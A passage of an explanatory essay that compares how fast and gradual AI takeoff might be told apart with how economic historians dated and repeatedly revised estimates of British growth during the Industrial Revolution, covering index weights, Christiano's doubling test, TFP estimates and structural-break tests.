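# Telling a fast AI takeoff from a gradual one: lessons from dating the Industrial Revolution

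## What counts as a discontinuity

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from hand work to powered machinery and factories that began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century and later spread to much of the world. Historians largely agree on the dates of inventions such as the spinning jenny and the steam engine, because patents record them. They dispute when the British economy as a whole began to grow faster, and how abruptly. Nobody at the time recorded national output each year, so economic historians have estimated it from trade figures, tax records and scattered accounts of single industries. Estimates made around 1960 show output turning sharply upwards in the last decades of the eighteenth century, but most of those made since the 1980s show it climbing slowly over several generations.

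AI forecasters look to the Industrial Revolution because growth rose to a new rate and stayed there. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, gives the usual argument that British output per head grew about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and about 1.02% a year by 1850, so if the growth rate could rise roughly fifteenfold then, nobody should rule out a tenfold rise today. Clancy thinks this argument is overstated, for a reason discussed below. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, by the research project AI Impacts, gives further reasons to study the period. If the Industrial Revolution was a freak departure from the long-run trend, then new technologies can sometimes change the course of the world economy by themselves. If it was one in a sequence of "growth modes", each faster than the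 last, another may be on its way. Both lessons depend on the shape of the historical curve, which people describe in loose terms.

### Jumps, breaks and accelerations

A discontinuity is a departure from an earlier trend that is too large to be ordinary variation in that trend. It may be a level jump, where progress steps up once and then resumes its old rate, or a trend break, where the rate itself changes lastingly from some date on. Steady acceleration is not a discontinuity, because the rate rises gradually year after year and the trend does not break at any particular date.

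Suppose an index has been rising 10 points a year. In case A, it jumps 10 points and then goes back to rising 10 a year. In case B, it starts rising 20 a year. In case C, the yearly gain grows by 5 points every year.

| Points gained after | Case A: level jump | Case B: trend break | Case C: steady acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 years | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| 3 years | 40 | 60 | 60 |
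| 4 years | 50 | 80 | 90 |

After one year the data for A and B are identical, with both up 20 points, so no statistical method can tell them apart. After two years they are up 30 and 40, and the gap keeps widening. Case C trails B at first, draws level in the third year and then pulls ahead. Because C accelerates evenly, it has no single break to date. If a single break is fitted to a series like this anyway, the best-fitting date lands near the middle of the period the data cover and moves when the data are extended. The research group Epoch AI acknowledges a version of this problem in its work on AI progress, which assumed one breakpoint although real accelerations might be more continuous.

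AI Impacts has measured jumps in dozens of technologies by how many years ahead of the previous trend they came. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation. If a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 delivers a hundred years of progress in five. The invention therefore came 95 years early. Ten years early counts as a moderate discontinuity and a hundred as a large one. On this scale, the jump in case A amounts to a single year.

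This method finds jumps but can miss breaks in the trend. Land speed records had a break with hardly a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that no record came more than ten years ahead of a linear trend through all the records, yet the pace went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, had both a jump and a break. A compound found in 1987 raised the highest working temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the rate then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

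"Ordinary variation" also needs a measure. Clancy's objection is that when average growth is 0.07% a year, ten times the average is only 0.7%, and single years of that kind were fairly common at the outset of the Industrial Revolution. Years at ten times the world's long-run average are much rarer now. Relative to the year-to-year scatter in growth rates, an equally large acceleration today would take the leading economies to about 2.8% a year. This comparison is a good measure of how startling the change would look in the figures, but a weaker guide to what is possible, because much of the scatter in a farming economy came from harvests, which have little to do with how far new technology can raise the average.

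### Indices, weights and scales

Most of the series in these disputes are indices, which combine many series into one by giving each a weight. If cotton makes up a tenth of an economy and grows 10% a year while everything else grows 1%, total output grows 1.9%. If cotton's weight is three tenths instead, the same industry figures give 3.7%. Much of the argument over British growth has been about such weights.

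Total growth can also accelerate steadily while each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. If cotton starts at a tenth of the economy and its share rises as the industry grows, then after twenty years cotton makes up 38% of the economy and total growth has reached 4.4%.

The two measures of AI progress that matter most here are built differently. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number, on a scale that puts Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which infers how difficult each benchmark is from models that have taken several of them. Success on harder benchmarks counts for more.

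The evaluation group METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

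Whether either measure shows a break depends partly on the scale of the graph. Equal distances stand for equal amounts on an ordinary scale and for equal ratios on a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as going from 50 to 100, and growth at a constant percentage makes a straight line. In METR's first measurements, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, so it more than tripled each year. On an ordinary scale, the latest year's growth in such a record is always larger than all the earlier growth combined, so it always looks like a takeoff. On a logarithmic scale the same record is a straight line, and only a bend in it would be a trend break.

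The ECI already behaves somewhat like a logarithmic scale. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. If the index in the example above were the ECI, its old pace of 10 points a year would quadruple the horizon each year. Case A would add only one extra quadrupling, while in case B the horizon would grow sixteenfold every year.

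The choice of curve can matter even more than the choice of scale. The *Great Eastern*, a huge Victorian steamship, was around 400 years ahead of schedule if the size of earlier ships is assumed to have been growing exponentially. AI Impacts found that a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than any exponential, reduces this to 11 or 13 years. Most of the discontinuity therefore depends on what trend one expected beforehand.

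### Fast and gradual takeoff

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the transition from AI of limited influence to AI that transforms the world. A fast takeoff takes months to a year or two, while a gradual one takes many years and has visible intermediate stages. These timescales have changed since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which used "fast" for minutes to days and "slow" for decades or centuries.

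People also choose different start and end points for takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) gives the classic definition as the time from AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people, to superintelligence, but complains that both points are hard to define. Cotra would rather ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring once AI had automated the intellectual side of science. Tom Davidson, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

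The older term for a gradual takeoff, "slow takeoff", has caused a good deal of confusion. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth transition may take less calendar time than an abrupt one. Neither "slow" nor "gradual" specifies when the transition begins, so someone can expect powerful AI next year and a gradual takeoff after it.

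The best-known test for telling a fast takeoff from a gradual one comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Christiano took over the gradualist position that the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008, and restated it in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. By his test, a takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

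The rule of 70 relates these doublings to growth rates. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth gives the approximate doubling time in years. The rule works well at low rates but fails at very high ones, so it helps to have the exact figures too. For comparison, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects predictions from people in the AI industry and argues against them. Its own baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years is 4–5% growth a year.

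| Yearly growth | Doubling time by the rule of 70 | Exact doubling time | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 23 years | roughly the world economy in recent decades |
| 5% | 14 years | 14 years | top of Moll and Imas's baseline |
| 15% | 4.7 years | 5.0 years | top of the range given by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic |
| 19% | 3.7 years | 4.0 years | the four-year doubling in Christiano's test |
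| 30% | 2.3 years | 2.6 years | Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* |
| 100% | 0.7 years | 1 year | the one-year doubling; also Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, on the 2030s |

A takeoff can be gradual in Christiano's sense and still cause upheaval. A world economy that went from 3% annual growth to 30% and stayed there would count as gradual, even though it would double about every two and a half years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) scaled the test to slower economies, looking for times when world output doubled in n years before it had ever doubled in 4n years. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one in the six millennia before that, around the start of farming, where the figures are sparse. It did not find one during the Industrial Revolution, which was therefore gradual by this standard.

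The test can also miss gradual improvement in AI, because the effect on output can still appear suddenly, as the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes. Christiano's reply to the post uses a simple model in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output has grown from almost nothing to match human output, so total output has very nearly doubled. A little growth in human output completes that doubling, which makes the takeoff gradual by the test.

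If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces an eighth as much as humans do. Total output has risen by only an eighth in the four years before that. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout. The arithmetic is the same as for cotton, but with a much faster-growing industry. Christiano expected the need for people and AI to work together to slow the takeoff in practice. Even so, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff by his test from 30% to 40–50%, with most of the probability on worlds close to the boundary.

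### Knowing at the time and knowing afterwards

A real-time estimate uses only the data available at its date. An estimate made with hindsight has two advantages over it. The first is that it includes later points on the curve, which show whether a good year was the first of many. AI Impacts waits for such points before changing a trend. It keeps the old trend after one surprising advance, but generally starts a new, faster one after two in a row. It also reports that a stretch that once looked steep turned out, after a few slow years, to be noise around a flatter line.

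The other advantage is revision, a change in the published figure for a past period after someone adopts new sources, weights or methods. Revision is familiar from economic history, and AI measures undergo it too. Epoch AI refits its whole index as results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even when nobody has retested that model. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model and cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. Such a correction lowers the curve and also flattens its end, where people look for a speed-up. The newest points are also the least reliable for another reason. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* began to carry a warning that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

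Three questions therefore apply to every kind of evidence, from eighteenth-century customs ledgers to last month's benchmark scores: whether the rate changed, when it changed, and how soon afterwards anyone could have known. Good evidence on the first question can be poor evidence on the others. If each reading of the index in cases A and B may be off by 15 points in either direction, the ranges for the two cases overlap until the fifth year, because the gap between them grows by only 10 points a year from the second year on. That delay is not a problem for a historian of the eighteenth century, but a fast takeoff would be over before anyone could tell the two cases apart.

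## Estimates of British output and how they were revised

Economic historians have revised their estimates of British growth in the early nineteenth century by more than growth itself seems to have changed. Around 1980, the standard estimate was that national output grew 2.7% a year between 1801 and 1830. The current estimate is 1.6%, 1.1 percentage points lower. Current estimates still show growth accelerating around 1800, from roughly 1.2% a year to 1.6%, but that increase is less than half the size of the revision. Some of the revision came from new sources, but a good deal of it came from decisions about weights and prices.

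### The sharp upturn in the early estimates

The German economist Walther Hoffmann published one of the first long series for British industrial production in *British Industry, 1700–1950* (1955). He combined output records from single industries into an index, and its growth picks up at about 1770, the year James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny. The date fitted the account that historians such as T. S. Ashton had already given, in which a burst of inventions transformed the economy.

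Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole extended the exercise to the whole economy in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962). Knick Harley, an economic historian whose own figures later replaced many of theirs, describes their method in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*. For the eighteenth century, they combined farming, export industries, home industries, rent and services, and government and defence into one index, using weights from around 1700. Only government spending had a direct record, so they estimated the rest from other data. They assumed that farm output and services, which made up nearly three-quarters of the index, grew more or less with population. They estimated the output of home industries from excise duties, which are taxes on goods made at home, and the output of export industries from the combined official values of imports and exports.

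Their index speeds up in the 1740s and again, more strongly, in the 1780s and 1790s. Harley traces both upturns to the stand-ins. Population growth quickened in the 1740s, which was bound to lift an index made up mostly of population data, and foreign trade grew faster in the 1780s and 1790s. Deane and Cole then used the growth of population and trade to explain the growth of output, which Harley finds close to circular. Trade was also a doubtful guide to British industry, because a war or a growing colonial population could raise exports without any change in British workshops.

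Deane and Cole had better data for the nineteenth century. They combined census figures on occupations with wage data and added property incomes from tax assessments to estimate national income at the prices of each census year. To get real output, they had to divide by a price index. If money income doubles over thirty years while prices fall by a third, real income triples, growing by 3.7% a year. If prices fall by only a fifth, real income reaches two and a half times its starting level, growing by 3.1% a year. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, attributes their overestimate for the early nineteenth century to an unsuitable price index.

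Some of the evidence in the book was hard to reconcile with its main estimates. Deane and Cole's index of manufacturing more than doubled between 1770 and 1800, but by their own industry estimates textile output grew by only a third. The rest of manufacturing would have had to grow much faster than textiles, the most celebrated industry of the age. Their investment figures also didn't fit well with their income figures. The American economist W. W. Rostow had argued in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) that Britain went through a "take-off" in the late eighteenth century, with a rapid rise in investment. Deane and Cole's income series looked rather like a take-off, but their investment series rose gradually over some seven decades, and if it had a discontinuity, it came with the railways.

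### How cotton's weight doubled

Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, found that industry had grown about a third more slowly in the decades around 1800 than existing estimates showed. His index rose 1.5–1.7% a year from 1770 to 1815, which implies roughly 2.4% for the older estimates. From 1815 to 1841 it rose 2.9–3.3% a year. Industry was the most dynamic part of the economy, so national income must have grown more slowly. Harley's figures implied that income per head grew only 0.33% a year before 1815 and 0.86% after.

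Much of the difference arose because Hoffmann assumed that industries with no usable records grew at the average rate of the industries for which he had figures. This gave too much weight to cotton and iron, the two fastest-growing industries, because both were among those with records. Each should have had a weight of about 6%. If records cover half of industry, an industry with 6% of the total makes up 12% of the recorded half, and applying that half's average growth to the rest gives the industry a weight of 12% in the whole.

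It matters so much because cotton was an outlier. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output rose about 2,200%, to 23 times its original level. Iron output rose 350%, and output in most other industries rose between 40% and 200%. Suppose industrial output in 1770 was 100, and everything except cotton rose by 80%.

| Cotton's share in 1770 | Cotton in 1815 | Everything else in 1815 | Total in 1815 | Growth a year |
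|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 180 | 180 | 1.3% |
| 6% | 138 | 169 | 307 | 2.5% |
| 12% | 276 | 158 | 434 | 3.3% |

Doubling cotton's weight adds 0.8 points a year to industrial growth for 45 years, even though each industry's own record stays the same. The year the weights come from also matters. If 6% is cotton's share at the end of the period instead of the beginning, the same industries give total growth of only 1.4% a year, or 1.6% with a weight of 12%. By the standards of the later economy, an index with early weights exaggerates the importance of an industry that was about to boom, but neither early nor late weights are simply wrong.

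Slower growth also implies a higher starting point, because the revisers accepted Deane and Cole's figures for where the economy ended up. An industry that grows 3% a year for seventy years reaches about eight times its original size, while one that grows 2% a year reaches about four times. If both end at the same level in 1840, the slower one must have started twice as large. Harley accordingly found that industrial output in the middle of the eighteenth century was nearly twice what historians had assumed. In *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, Harley (2019) considers this probably the most significant result of the revision. Britain was already fairly rich and industrial before the famous machines arrived, so the transformation after 1770 was smaller than historians had thought.

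### The Crafts-Harley view and later revisions

Nicholas Crafts was reworking the national figures at about the same time. In *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985), he replaced Deane and Cole's price index and compiled new series for farming, industry and services. His revisions lowered estimated growth in total output from 2.7% to 2.0% a year for the first three decades of the nineteenth century, but only from 1.1% to 1.0% for the last four of the eighteenth. He estimated industrial growth at 2.15% a year between 1770 and 1815, well above Harley's rate. In 1989, in work with Stephen Leybourne and Terence Mills on long-run industrial trends, he lowered his estimate to 1.4%, below Harley's.

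In 1992, Crafts and Harley jointly estimated industrial growth at 1.5% a year. Their conclusion that British growth accelerated gradually, because the fast-changing industries were a small part of the economy, is known as the "Crafts-Harley view". Even in the 1840s, cotton, iron and steam together accounted for less than a quarter of manufacturing. Harley and Crafts later estimated how much each industry had added to national productivity growth between 1780 and 1860. Cotton's productivity rose 1.9% a year and farming's only 0.7%, but farming added more to the national rate (0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.13 for cotton) because it had a weight of 27% and cotton only 7%.

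| Estimate | Industry, 1770–1815 | Economy, 1760–1800 | Economy, 1801–1830 | Economy, 1831–1860 | Main change from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann (1955) | about 2.4% | – | – | – | Long index of industrial output |
| Deane and Cole (1962) | – | 1.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% | Whole economy, from population, trade and money incomes |
| Harley (1982) | 1.5–1.7% | – | – | – | Lower weights for cotton and iron: down |
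| Crafts (1985) | 2.15% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | New price index and sector series: down, though industry above Harley |
| Crafts, Leybourne and Mills (1989) | 1.4% | – | – | – | Re-estimate of industrial production: down |
| Crafts and Harley (1992) | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% | Joint restatement: industry slightly up, economy slightly down |
| Broadberry and colleagues (2015) | – | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.4% | Farm records and re-chained weights: up before 1800, down after |

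The most recent figures in the table come from a reconstruction of English and British output back to 1270, which Broadberry (2022) describes in *British Economic Growth and Development*. To estimate farm output, he and his colleagues multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, and the number of animals by what each produced, using large samples of farm accounts for the years after 1720. This improved on using population as a proxy for harvests. They took the weights of the three main sectors from a detailed table of the economy in 1841, projected them backwards, and changed them about every fifty years.

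The 2015 estimates provide new evidence on farming, but for industry after 1700 they use the Crafts-Harley index with some additional series. Their services figures follow Deane and Cole's approach with adjustments, and still assume that housing and domestic service grew exactly as fast as population. Historians often cite the 2015 estimates as confirming the Crafts-Harley view, but the two could hardly differ much on the disputed question of how fast industry grew, because they share most of an index.

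Some of the later revisions were upward. Growth for 1760–1800 is slightly higher in the later estimates than in Crafts and Harley's version, and even a little higher than in the figures based on Deane and Cole. Crafts (2014), in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, concluded that industrial productivity had grown faster than he and others once believed, though still more slowly than the writers before them had claimed. Research on occupations had shown that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than anyone had assumed in the 1980s. The industrial workforce therefore grew less afterwards, and a given rise in output meant a larger rise per worker.

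The same research narrowed a puzzling productivity gap between farming and the rest of the economy. In the Crafts-Harley figures, farming had 37% of output in 1760 but 48% of workers, so the average farm worker produced only 64% as much as the average worker elsewhere. A gap that large would mean that many people were in the wrong job. According to Harley, more recent work puts about 40% of men in farming by mid-century. With the same share of output, that would raise the ratio to 88%.

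Estimates of growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined, fell by the largest proportion. TFP growth is output growth minus the contributions of capital and labour. In 1981 Charles Feinstein used Deane and Cole's output figures to calculate that TFP grew 1.3% a year in 1801–31. Crafts and Harley later estimated that output grew 1.9% a year over the same period, capital 1.7% and labour 1.4%. With half the weight on each input, TFP growth is 1.9 − 0.85 − 0.7, or 0.35% a year. In 2019 Crafts put it at 0.19%, using the 2015 output series and hours worked instead of numbers of workers. Since 1981 the estimate of output growth had fallen by 40% and that of TFP growth by 85%, because any error in output growth carries over in full to the smaller residual.

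Estimates of productivity growth also depend on the method used. Crafts's 1985 figure was 0.7%, twice what he and Harley published in 1992. Antràs and Voth (2003), in *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution*, point out that 0.15 percentage points of this drop came from a change in how inputs were counted, not from revised estimates of British output. Crafts had originally counted land as a third input, but the 1992 calculation left it out and put more weight on capital, which was growing much faster than land. Crafts also considers the available estimates of working hours not very reliable. In one alternative set, hours rise so much by 1800 that output per hour would have fallen since 1760.

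### Uncounted industries and unexpected exports

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson attacked the new figures in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992). Crafts had assumed that services grew no faster than industry, although transport, finance and the law were visibly changing. The industrial index omitted glass, pottery, chemicals, distilling and much of metalworking, and did not account for improvements in quality. Small new firms often left no records. Berg and Hudson argued that these problems all led to underestimates of growth, rather than cancelling out as growth accountants tend to hope.

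They were probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is harder to establish. Suppose the badly measured activities made up a quarter of the economy. To bring total growth for 1801–31 back up from 1.9% to 2.7%, they would have had to grow 3.2 points a year faster than Crafts and Harley allowed. A few trades may have done so for three decades, but it is difficult to believe that a quarter of the economy did. A more modest error of one point a year would add only 0.25 points to total growth.

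Changes in quality are a more serious problem, because no later recount of output can recover them. If cloth became finer and more even while its recorded price per yard stayed the same, neither an output index nor a price index would show the improvement.

Berg and Hudson also questioned the method itself. Crafts had estimated trends in industrial production for seven European countries, and only Britain and Hungary showed a prolonged increase in the trend rate of growth. Since other evidence leaves little doubt that Germany and Russia also industrialised rapidly, Berg and Hudson inferred that either the national figures were far from accurate or national growth trends were a poor way to detect economic transformation. The test did detect Britain's industrialisation, but because it missed Germany's, a negative result is weak evidence that a country did not industrialise rapidly.

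Other critics challenged the data and the industry weights behind the estimates. According to Antràs and Voth, Julian Hoppit had already stressed that the evidence for the weights was fragile. R. V. Jackson argued for giving more weight to faster-growing industries, and found that industrial growth sped up as early as the 1780s. His index differs little overall from Crafts and Harley's, and they accepted it as a possible reading of the data. They also accepted his correction of an error in Crafts's figures for commerce. Javier Cuenca Esteban used customs records to argue that cotton output had grown faster than Crafts and Harley estimated, which would have raised total growth markedly. Crafts and Harley defended their figures, and few historians have adopted Cuenca Esteban's.

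Peter Temin's objection, in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), relied on trade patterns rather than output figures. If technical progress had been confined to cotton and iron, Britain should have specialised in those goods and imported its other manufactures. But it kept exporting pottery, silverware, soap, stationery and many other products. Temin concluded that a wide range of industries must have become more productive.

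Harley and Crafts answered with a numerical model of trade between Britain and the rest of the world. They started from the economy of 1841 and worked back to 1770 by shrinking the population and removing the technical progress in farming, textiles and metals. This raised the real cost of making cotton cloth, for example, to about six times its 1841 level. They assumed no progress in the other export industries, yet those industries' exports still grew 2.3 times between 1770 and 1841 in the model, close to the 2.1 times in the historical record.

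According to Harley, Britain needed exports from its older, untransformed industries to help pay for more imported food. Population more than doubled between 1770 and 1840, and British farmland could not keep up. Cotton exports soared, but by the late 1820s the price of a standard printing cloth had fallen, relative to other goods, to about a fifth of its level in the early 1780s, so the extra exports earned far less than their volume suggests. When Harley and Crafts removed the limits on farmland from the model, exports from the older industries grew by a factor of only 1.2. When they instead gave those industries productivity growth of 0.5% a year, with slightly different assumptions about demand, exports grew by a factor of 3.4, which is too much.

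The model also gets some trade figures wrong. Exports of metal goods grow 31-fold in it, when they actually grew less than fivefold, and food imports grow about twice as much as they really did. Harley admits that he and Crafts chose some of the key parameters without serious statistical estimation. The model still shows that Temin's inference does not follow, since a country can go on exporting soap without getting any better at making it. But it does not show that soap makers failed to improve. Pereira (2010), in *Localized or generalized growth*, found breaks in the growth of most British industries, so faster growth, at least, was not confined to cotton and iron.

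### Checks from wages, rents and interest

All the estimates so far rest on quantities of goods, but historians know far more about prices in this period. Output eventually becomes somebody's income, so wages offer a rough check. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, compiled new figures for earnings and the cost of living, and adjusted them for unemployment, family size and the costs of town life. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, or about 0.2% a year, which is hard to reconcile with a boom.

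Real wages are only a rough test of output growth, because the gains could have gone to people other than workers, or prices could have moved against workers. Crafts found in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* that output per worker grew faster than real earnings, yet labour's share of national income hardly changed. This was possible because workers mostly bought things other than what they made. Their wages kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of the goods they produced, but lagged when measured against the prices of what they consumed. Feinstein's figures therefore make growth look somewhat slower than it was. Crafts (2021) adds in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* that even slow wage growth may have been a good outcome, given how fast the population was rising.

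Antràs and Voth carried out a fuller check using the payments to all three inputs. The value of national output must equal what capital, labour and land earn. Total earnings can grow because there are more inputs or because each unit of input earns more. TFP growth is the growth of output minus the growth of inputs, so it must equal the growth in real earnings per unit:

TFP growth = capital's share × growth in its real return + labour's share × growth in real wages + land's share × growth in real rents

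For 1800–1830, their first estimate has the return on capital growing 0.82% a year, wages 0.34% and rents 0.87%. Weighting these by the shares of capital, labour and land in output (35%, 50% and 15%) gives TFP growth of 0.59% a year. Their preferred version, which used a broader price index and allowed for the share of output taken by indirect taxes, gave 0.54%. For 1770–1830 as a whole they found 0.41%, compared with 0.34% for the Crafts-Harley figures on a similar basis.

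This agreement is stronger evidence than that of the 2015 series, because the sources are different. If the industries that Berg and Hudson had in mind were growing very fast, somebody should have been earning the proceeds. However, the price and quantity methods both assume competitive markets and constant returns to scale, and both rely on price indices that miss improvements in quality. Antràs and Voth also acknowledge that entrepreneurs may have earned returns that their three inputs leave out.

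Antràs and Voth had no usable series for private interest rates, so they used the yield on government bonds, after checking that it moved broadly in line with mortgage rates and the returns on charities' assets. 1800 is also a poor year at which to divide the data. They averaged over decades, so their figure for 1770–1800 compares the 1770s with the first decade of the 1800s, when the Napoleonic Wars had pushed prices very high. They say this may depress measured returns on capital and land at that date. If so, it makes growth before 1800 look too slow and growth after it too fast.

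Gregory Clark's estimates, also built from incomes, show a quite different pattern. He finds that TFP growth rose to 1.0% a year in 1800–1830 and then fell almost to its initial rate.

| TFP growth a year | About 1770–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein (1981), from Deane and Cole's output | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Crafts and Harley (1992) | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.8% |
| Antràs and Voth, preferred | 0.27% | 0.54% | 0.33% |
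| Clark (2001) | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.22% |
| Crafts (2019) | 0.16% | 0.19% | 0.46% |

Clark's row is a possible starting point for defending a sudden break around 1800. Antràs and Voth attribute the difference between his results and theirs mainly to his wage series and his method of calculating the cost of capital. To examine the wages, Robert Allen compared Clark's and Feinstein's price indices item by item in *Pessimism preserved*. He found that some of Clark's changes improved the index but many made it worse. When Allen built an index from the best parts of both, the index and the resulting growth of real wages were much closer to Feinstein's.

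The length of the working year also complicates estimates based on incomes. Most surviving wage records give a daily rate, so calculating annual income requires knowing how many days people worked. Comparing day wages with the pay of workers hired by the year gives estimates of less than 150 days in the Middle Ages and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. A series that assumes a fixed number of days therefore overstates medieval incomes and misses much of the growth since then.

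The estimates in the table differ on whether productivity growth rose or fell after 1830. In an earlier draft, *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution* (2000), Antràs and Voth preferred estimates of 0.12%, 0.49% and 0.56% for the three periods, so growth rose throughout. In the published version it slows in the last period, largely because they revised the growth in the return on capital after 1830 from 0.74% a year to −0.21%.

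### What the revisions left in place

Since Deane and Cole, estimates of annual output growth have stayed between 1.0% and 1.2% for the last four decades of the eighteenth century and between 2.4% and 2.5% for the middle of the nineteenth. E. A. Wrigley notes in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that estimates of the economy's size in the mid-nineteenth century had also hardly changed in forty years. It is therefore about as certain as anything in this field that growth more than doubled. Nearly all the revisions have been to the three decades between these two periods. In the older estimates, all the acceleration comes around 1800 and growth then slows slightly, whereas in the newer ones growth rises in stages until well after 1830.

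The revisions also did not change the finding that productivity grew slowly before 1800. Every estimate in the table above, including the one based on Deane and Cole, is below 0.3% a year. The spinning jenny, the water frame and James Watt's steam engine came into use in those decades, but no estimate has shown that they raised the efficiency of the economy as a whole by much at the time.

Growth per head looks even less like a break. In Crafts's 1985 figures, which Wrigley quotes, output per head grew 0.31% a year in 1700–60 and 0.35% in 1780–1801, so most of the early speed-up in total output came from population growth. Broadberry puts the average for 1700–1870 at 0.48%. He finds that output per head grew slightly faster after the Black Death, and again in the late seventeenth century, than in the first half of the nineteenth. The population was falling in both earlier periods, which left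 more land and capital for each survivor. In the nineteenth century, output per head grew at a similar rate while the population rose rapidly, which was new. Years of shrinking output also became rarer and milder.

The date of the change has been revised much more. Productivity first grew by more than 1% a year in 1801–30 according to Feinstein's 1981 figures, but in 1856–73 according to Crafts's 2019 figures. The date has moved about fifty years later, even though Feinstein was already writing a century and a half after the events.

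## Statistical tests for the date of the break

A table of period averages can only place a change at the boundary between two periods. Deane and Cole's nineteenth-century figures start in 1801, the year of the first British census, so an acceleration that appears to begin then may have begun some years earlier or later. Broadberry and his colleagues' 2015 reconstruction has a figure for every year from 1270, so economists can fit a trend that bends and look for the year in which a bend fits best.

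### Fitting a trend that bends

The simplest trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a starting level plus a constant times the number of years. To let the trend bend in a year T, one adds a variable that is zero up to T and then counts 1, 2, 3 and so on:

log output = a + b × (years since the start) + c × (years since T) + error

Output grows at rate b before T and at b + c afterwards, so the coefficient c measures the trend break, and its standard error measures the precision of that estimate. Adding more variables of this kind produces a segmented trend, a series of straight lines joined at the break dates.

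A structural-break test checks whether the extra term improves the fit by more than chance would. This is simple if the date comes from outside the data. If the researcher tries every year and keeps the best one, some year will usually look significant by chance, so the test has to be stricter. Pereira searched the records of British industries for 1750–1800 this way. For each candidate year he let the trend change in level, slope and sometimes curvature, and he kept the year with the largest test statistic. With three changes at a date fixed in advance, a statistic of about 8 would be significant at the 5% level. Pereira required 31, which allows both for the search and for the possibility that shocks to output never fade.

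Even by this standard he found breaks in most industries, but not in coal or copper. Growth of woollen cloth rose from 0.6% to 1.6% a year in 1773, and growth of cotton yarn from 3.1% to 7.9% in 1781. Some results rest on very little data. Growth of sugar appears to rise from 1.4% to 8.4% a year in 1797, but the period has only three years left from which to estimate the new rate.

The choice of index affected the size of the break more than its date. Hoffmann's index of total industry has a break in 1780, when growth rose from 1.0% to 3.4% a year, while the Crafts-Harley index has one in 1773, when growth rose from 0.7% to 1.7%. The test can find only one break at a time, so Pereira ran a separate search for 1800–1850. Industrial growth accelerated in that period too, but he could not tell how much of this was recovery from the Napoleonic Wars.

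### Crafts and Mills's segmented trends

*Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) is the fullest statistical study of the 2015 output figures. It extends the series to 1913 and fits a segmented trend to output per person. In the fitted trend, output per person grows by 0.026% a year until 1663, 0.842% from then until 1707, 0.272% until 1822 and 1.029% until 1913.

| Period | Trend growth of output per person, a year | 95% interval |
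|---|---|---|
| Before 1663, apart from 1348–52 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% |
| After 1822 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% |

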